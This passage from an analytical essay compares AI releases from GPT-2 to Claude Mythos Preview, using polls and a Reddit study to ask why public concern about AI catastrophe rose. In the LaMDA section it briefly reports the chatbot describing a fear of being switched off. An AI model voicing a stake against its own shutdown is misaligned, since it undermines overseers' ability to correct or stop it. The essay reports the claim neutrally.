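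It is less clear that ordinary people had to know ChatGPT to take a warning about AI seriously. The Columbia Journalism Review cites a Fox News poll from April 2023 in which about half of voters said they were not very or not at all familiar with programs like it. Some of them must have been among the majority who supported a pause that month. They had little or no experience of their own to check the warnings against, so they had to take other people's word for what chatbots could do and how dangerous the next ones might be.

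## What do other releases show about which differences mattered?

Several other AI models had some but not all of ChatGPT's features, and people's reactions to them help separate causes that arrived almost together in 2022 and 2023. For example, Meta offered Americans a free chatbot nearly four months before ChatGPT came out, and few people were delighted or alarmed by it. No single case settles much, because each model differed from ChatGPT in more than one way.

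### GPT-2 and the first model "too dangerous" to release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and withheld the full model. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, post abuse or fake content on social media, and send spam and phishing messages. All four are ways for people to deceive or harass each other. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

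The press described GPT-2 more dramatically than OpenAI did. Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, told readers of the Independent the next day that GPT-2 could write endless coherent prose. OpenAI reported that it gave reasonable results about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

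OpenAI then released the model in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was only 8% of the full size. Larger ones followed in May and August, and the complete model in November. OpenAI notes in its timeline that in May Adam King launched TalktoTransformer.com, a website where people could try the released versions. So people could play with a fluent language model a year before GPT-3, although not yet with the best version.

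The worry about fake news had some basis. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times, though a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. But OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full model.

GPT-2 shows that a developer can make headlines by calling its own model dangerous without starting a surge of concern about catastrophe. Polls are little help in measuring any change in concern, because HarrisX asked American voters about AI two months after the announcement and there is no comparable poll from before it. Both OpenAI's warning and the press coverage were about fake news, so GPT-2 is a poor test of what a warning about extinction would have done in 2019.

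AI researchers were not united behind the warning either. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* drew on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community to study how OpenAI shared GPT-2 and GPT-3. Many researchers objected to GPT-2's staged release because they wanted to study the model themselves. Researchers also often assumed they could do little to steer the social effects of their work. The public got a much clearer message from the field in 2023, when hundreds of scientists and executives signed the statement on extinction.

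### Four models released or revealed in 2022

In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed that LaMDA, the company's internal chatbot, was sentient. Lemoine published conversations in which LaMDA described a fear of being switched off. News outlets around the world covered the story, although readers could not talk to LaMDA themselves. Google said the evidence did not support his claim and dismissed him in July.

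LaMDA is a useful test of the idea that concern spreads when influential people use a capable model themselves. Lemoine, who worked at Google, used the chatbot, changed his mind and reached a huge audience, but most of the resulting debate was about consciousness and whether he had fooled himself. He asked people to respect LaMDA's wishes and did not warn that it would kill them. Google also said that hundreds of its staff had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims, so very few people who used the model reacted as he did.

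Kevin Roose's disturbing conversation with Bing's chatbot eight months later was similar in some ways. But by then his readers could try ChatGPT, and many already had, so they had more reason to think his experience might matter to them.

Meta released BlenderBot 3 on 5 August 2022. Its largest version had 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3, and Meta had trained it further on conversations. Anyone in the United States could chat with it on a website for free. Journalists soon got it to say that Mark Zuckerberg exploited people for money, and it repeated false claims about the 2020 election. They treated these statements as an embarrassment for Meta. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, later called the chatbot boring and blamed Meta's safety precautions.

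BlenderBot 3 is the closest we have to a test of what would have happened if OpenAI had released the 2020 version of GPT-3 as a free chatbot. If the chat window and free access had been the only important differences between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, BlenderBot 3 should have caused at least a small craze. Its failure suggests that people also had to get useful or surprising answers. The comparison is imperfect because Meta built BlenderBot 3 on its own imitation of GPT-3 and trained it mainly to make conversation, whereas OpenAI trained ChatGPT to do what people asked. Many people's distrust of Meta may also have hurt BlenderBot 3.

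Meta also built Galactica, a language model for science. The company put a public demo online on 15 November 2022 and withdrew it within three days. Users could ask for a scientific article on any subject, and some got confident accounts of things that had never happened, including a history of bears in space. Scientists complained loudly that it would fill the internet with plausible nonsense. Two weeks before ChatGPT's release, experts were still criticising a new language model for much the same reason that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had criticised GPT-3. ChatGPT also made things up, but people kept using it because they found enough other uses for it.

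Stable Diffusion, by contrast, was a success. Stability AI, a London company, released this image generator on 22 August 2022. It turned a written description into a picture within seconds, and anybody with a good graphics card could download it and run it at home. Artists objected that the developers had trained it on their work without permission and that it would take their jobs, while others worried about fake pornography. Those are serious harms, but few people concluded that AI might soon escape human control.

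Stable Diffusion succeeded without making people afraid of catastrophe, which suggests that using an impressive AI system is not always enough to cause that fear. The reason may be that it produces pictures. People can find a picture beautiful without thinking that the program understands anything, whereas they tend to see a good answer to a hard question as a sign of intelligence. An image generator also cannot make plans or talk about having wishes.

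Polls can't rule out that these four models frightened people a little. General concern had hardly changed by December 2022, so a large effect is unlikely. But neither YouGov nor Monmouth University asked about extinction between the LaMDA story and ChatGPT's release, so any fear of it that these models caused would appear only in later polls, as part of a change that others attribute to ChatGPT.

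### A model that almost nobody could use

In April 2026, seven years after GPT-2, Anthropic also announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and kept it from the public because of the harm it might do. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that it was available only to "a very restricted set of preview partners". Anthropic said the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had reportedly found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

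The release of Mythos was much more restricted than GPT-3's. Tens of thousands of developers were using OpenAI's platform nine months after the API opened, whereas Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026) puts the number of organisations with access to Mythos at about 50. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model but announced no plans to sell it. If concern depended on people using a model themselves, few people should have been concerned about Mythos.

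Some influential people apparently became concerned about Anthropic's Mythos even though the public had not used it. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about language models for years, concluded from Anthropic's announcement that the restrictions on the model were probably necessary. Build Fast with AI reports that Mythos prompted the Trump administration to consider government oversight of the most advanced models before companies deploy them. Build Fast with AI is a minor website, so the report needs confirmation, but if true it would be strong evidence that officials can become alarmed about a model the public has not used. Officials may also have had private briefings or demonstrations.

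The public's reaction is hard to detect. In late June 2026, eleven weeks after the announcement, Pew's measure of general concern was only two points higher than a year earlier, and sampling error alone could produce that difference. Pew also asked about AI in daily life, so a person could be very worried about hackers without changing her answer.

Anthropic's warning was easier to believe than OpenAI's warning about GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI predicted that people would misuse a text generator, which nobody could check at the time. Anthropic could point to specific flaws that the software's makers could confirm, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system.

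The audience was also more familiar with chatbots, which about half of American adults used by February 2026. When those users heard that Anthropic had built a far more capable model, they had something to compare it with. The reaction to Mythos therefore shows at most that people can be alarmed by a model they haven't used, not how officials would have reacted if none of them had ever seen a chatbot.

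### Did later models revive talk of existential threat?

If each big improvement made users more afraid, the fear should have come back with later models. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides one way to check. It covers 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum that opened the day after ChatGPT's release. A program searched the posts for recurring topics, and a language model then labeled every post for each of the 86 topics the researchers kept. In the table, the April 2025 figures are later peaks, and the other figures in the same column are for November 2025.

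| Topic | Share of posts in January 2023 | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Societal collapse and existential threats | 1.9% | 1.3% (April 2025) |
| Predictions about future AI | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Societal impacts, risks and controversies | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Attachment to AI or companionship with it | 0.6% | 3.8% (April 2025) |
| Using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Anger about product updates | 2.4% | 7.8% |

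Existential threat was a minor topic from the beginning. It made up 1.9% of the forum's posts, or between two and three of the average 125 posts a day over the three years. Its share seems to have risen and then fallen during 2023, but that pattern is not very reliable, because it appeared in only about half of the random samples Dai and colleagues drew from their data to test it. They found no statistically significant change over the whole period after correcting for the number of topics tested.

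The forum's users reacted strongly to some later models, but in other ways. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, more and more people wrote about confiding in ChatGPT or feeling attached to it. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, 27% of that week's posts were complaints about the new version, the loss of the old one or missing conversations.

These results count against the personal version of the explanation. People who post on r/ChatGPT have plenty of hands-on experience, but they did not talk more about existential threats as the models went through several rounds of improvement. Dai and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as "domestication", the process by which a strange new technology becomes an ordinary household product. But people post about what seems new or upsetting, so someone may still have believed that AI could end humanity after she stopped posting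 about it.

The study has other weaknesses for this purpose. It includes no posts from before ChatGPT, and the researchers left the first month out of their trends. They looked for turning points at the dates of twelve OpenAI releases, but did not include GPT-4's announcement in March 2023. Their method also suits gradual changes better than a week-long scare. Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population, and people who had become frightened of AI may have gone elsewhere to discuss it.

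### Comparing the cases

The table below compares these cases with GPT-3, the open API, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The last three columns are judgements, and another person could reasonably fill in some cells differently.

| Release | Free access | Chat format | Assistant-style fine-tuning | Capability compared with GPT-3 (judgement) | Prominent warnings (judgement) | Rise in catastrophic concern (judgement) |
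|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Smaller versions first | No | No | Lower | About misuse | No sign |
| GPT-3, 2020 | For approved applicants, at first | No | No | Same | Hardly any | Among a few specialists |
| Open API, November 2021 | Trial credit | No | By default from January 2022 | Same, then higher | Hardly any | Little or none |
| LaMDA, June 2022 | No | Yes | Yes, for conversation | Similar or higher | Claim of sentience | No sign |
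| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | In the US | Yes | Yes, for conversation | Similar or lower | Hardly any | No sign |
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Yes | No | No | Not comparable | About artists' rights and fake images | No sign |
| Galactica, November 2022 | For three days | No | No | Similar | About false science | No sign |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Higher | Few until March 2023 | Probably |
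| GPT-4, March 2023 | Limited, mainly through Bing | Yes | Yes | Much higher | About catastrophe | Probably, but hard to separate from ChatGPT's effect |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No | For partners | Yes | Far higher | About hacking | Perhaps among officials, no clear sign among the public |

Free access to a model seems neither necessary nor sufficient for concern about it. BlenderBot 3 and Stable Diffusion were free, and no surge followed. Most of the Americans who became concerned in the spring of 2023 had probably never knowingly used GPT-4, and Willison judged from an announcement that Mythos was dangerous enough to restrict. Free access to *some* good chatbot may still have been necessary, but no case in the table tests that, because ChatGPT was already available when people reacted to GPT-4 and Mythos.

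A chat format, assistant-style fine-tuning and free access were not enough to raise public concern either, since BlenderBot 3 had all three. It is unclear whether the general public would have become concerned without the chat format and fine-tuning, because both models that probably raised public concern were tuned chatbots. Gwern Branwen and Andy Jones became worried without a tuned chatbot, but they were specialists who already knew the arguments.

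Greater capability was not enough to cause a surge of concern, because developers could use GPT-3.5 for months before ChatGPT without one. It may have been necessary, though. Of the pairs in the table, BlenderBot 3 and ChatGPT come closest to the two matched cases that Mill's method requires, because they were alike in almost everything except the quality of their answers. But their makers had different reputations and had trained them to do different things.

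Polls also suggest that some of the fear existed before the famous warnings of spring 2023 and that those warnings were not enough to increase it, though the polls were few and asked different questions.

Ten cases cannot support firmer conclusions, especially as all the evidence of a large rise in public concern comes from one episode, which includes the releases of both ChatGPT and GPT-4. Polls cover only some of the other releases. For the rest there are only news stories, which makes a scare easier to miss.

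The cases also influenced one another, whereas statistical comparisons usually assume that each case is independent. OpenAI had been through the dispute over GPT-2 before it decided how to share GPT-3. People who remembered that GPT-2 had done little visible harm may have been slower to believe the next warning. ChatGPT made journalists and officials pay more attention to every model that followed.

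### Why no cause has a fixed share

It is tempting to ask what percentage of the surge was due to access and what percentage to better models. As with the yeast and the warmth in the baker's dough, there may be no single answer. Suppose that the number of people a model impresses depends on three things:

people impressed = people with access × share who get a good result × share who see its significance

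The numbers in this example are invented, and they are not estimates for GPT-3 or ChatGPT.

| | Early model | Later model | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | 50,000 | 50,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| Share who get a good result | 20% | 80% | 4 times |
| Share of those who see its significance | 10% | 25% | 2.5 times |
| People impressed | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 times |

The later model impresses 9,999,000 more people, but the share of that increase due to access depends on which change we make first. If we first widen access to 50 million users, the early model impresses a million people instead of 1,000, so access accounts for 999,000 of the increase, or 10%. If we first improve the results and the users' understanding, the number impressed rises from 1,000 to only 10,000. Wider access then adds the remaining 9,990,000, or 99.9%.

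| Factor | Share of the increase if it changes first | Share if it changes last |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 10% | 99.9% |
| Good results | 0.03% | 75% |
| Seeing the significance | 0.015% | 60% |

The first column adds up to about 10% and the second to about 235%, rather than 100%, because much of the increase happens only when the factors change together. Two people can therefore agree on every fact even if one says that access explains 10% of this increase and the other says 99.9%.

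Averaging over all six orders in which the three factors could change makes the shares add up to 100% and gives access 47%. Comparing the logarithms of the growth factors also makes them add up, but gives access 75%, because the logarithm of 1,000 is three-quarters that of 10,000. Both methods are reasonable, and the difference between their results comes only from the choice of method.

If any one factor in the formula is close to zero, large improvements in the others have little effect, so releases can fail for different reasons. BlenderBot 3 had plenty of potential users but gave few of them a result worth talking about. GPT-3 had some early testers who knew how to get good results, but it didn't have many testers.

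People can be impressed by a model without fearing it, so a formula for catastrophic concern would need at least one more factor, the share of impressed people who think such a capability could lead to disaster. That share seems to have been tiny for Stable Diffusion. Warnings could raise it without anyone using a new model, but they would frighten far more people if millions had just been impressed than if only a few thousand had.

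Real causes are probably even harder to separate than those in the example, where each factor can change without affecting the others. Wider access to ChatGPT probably also raised the share of users who got good results, because they could copy ideas from one another's posts. Some of the improvement that people credited to the model may therefore have come from the size of its audience.
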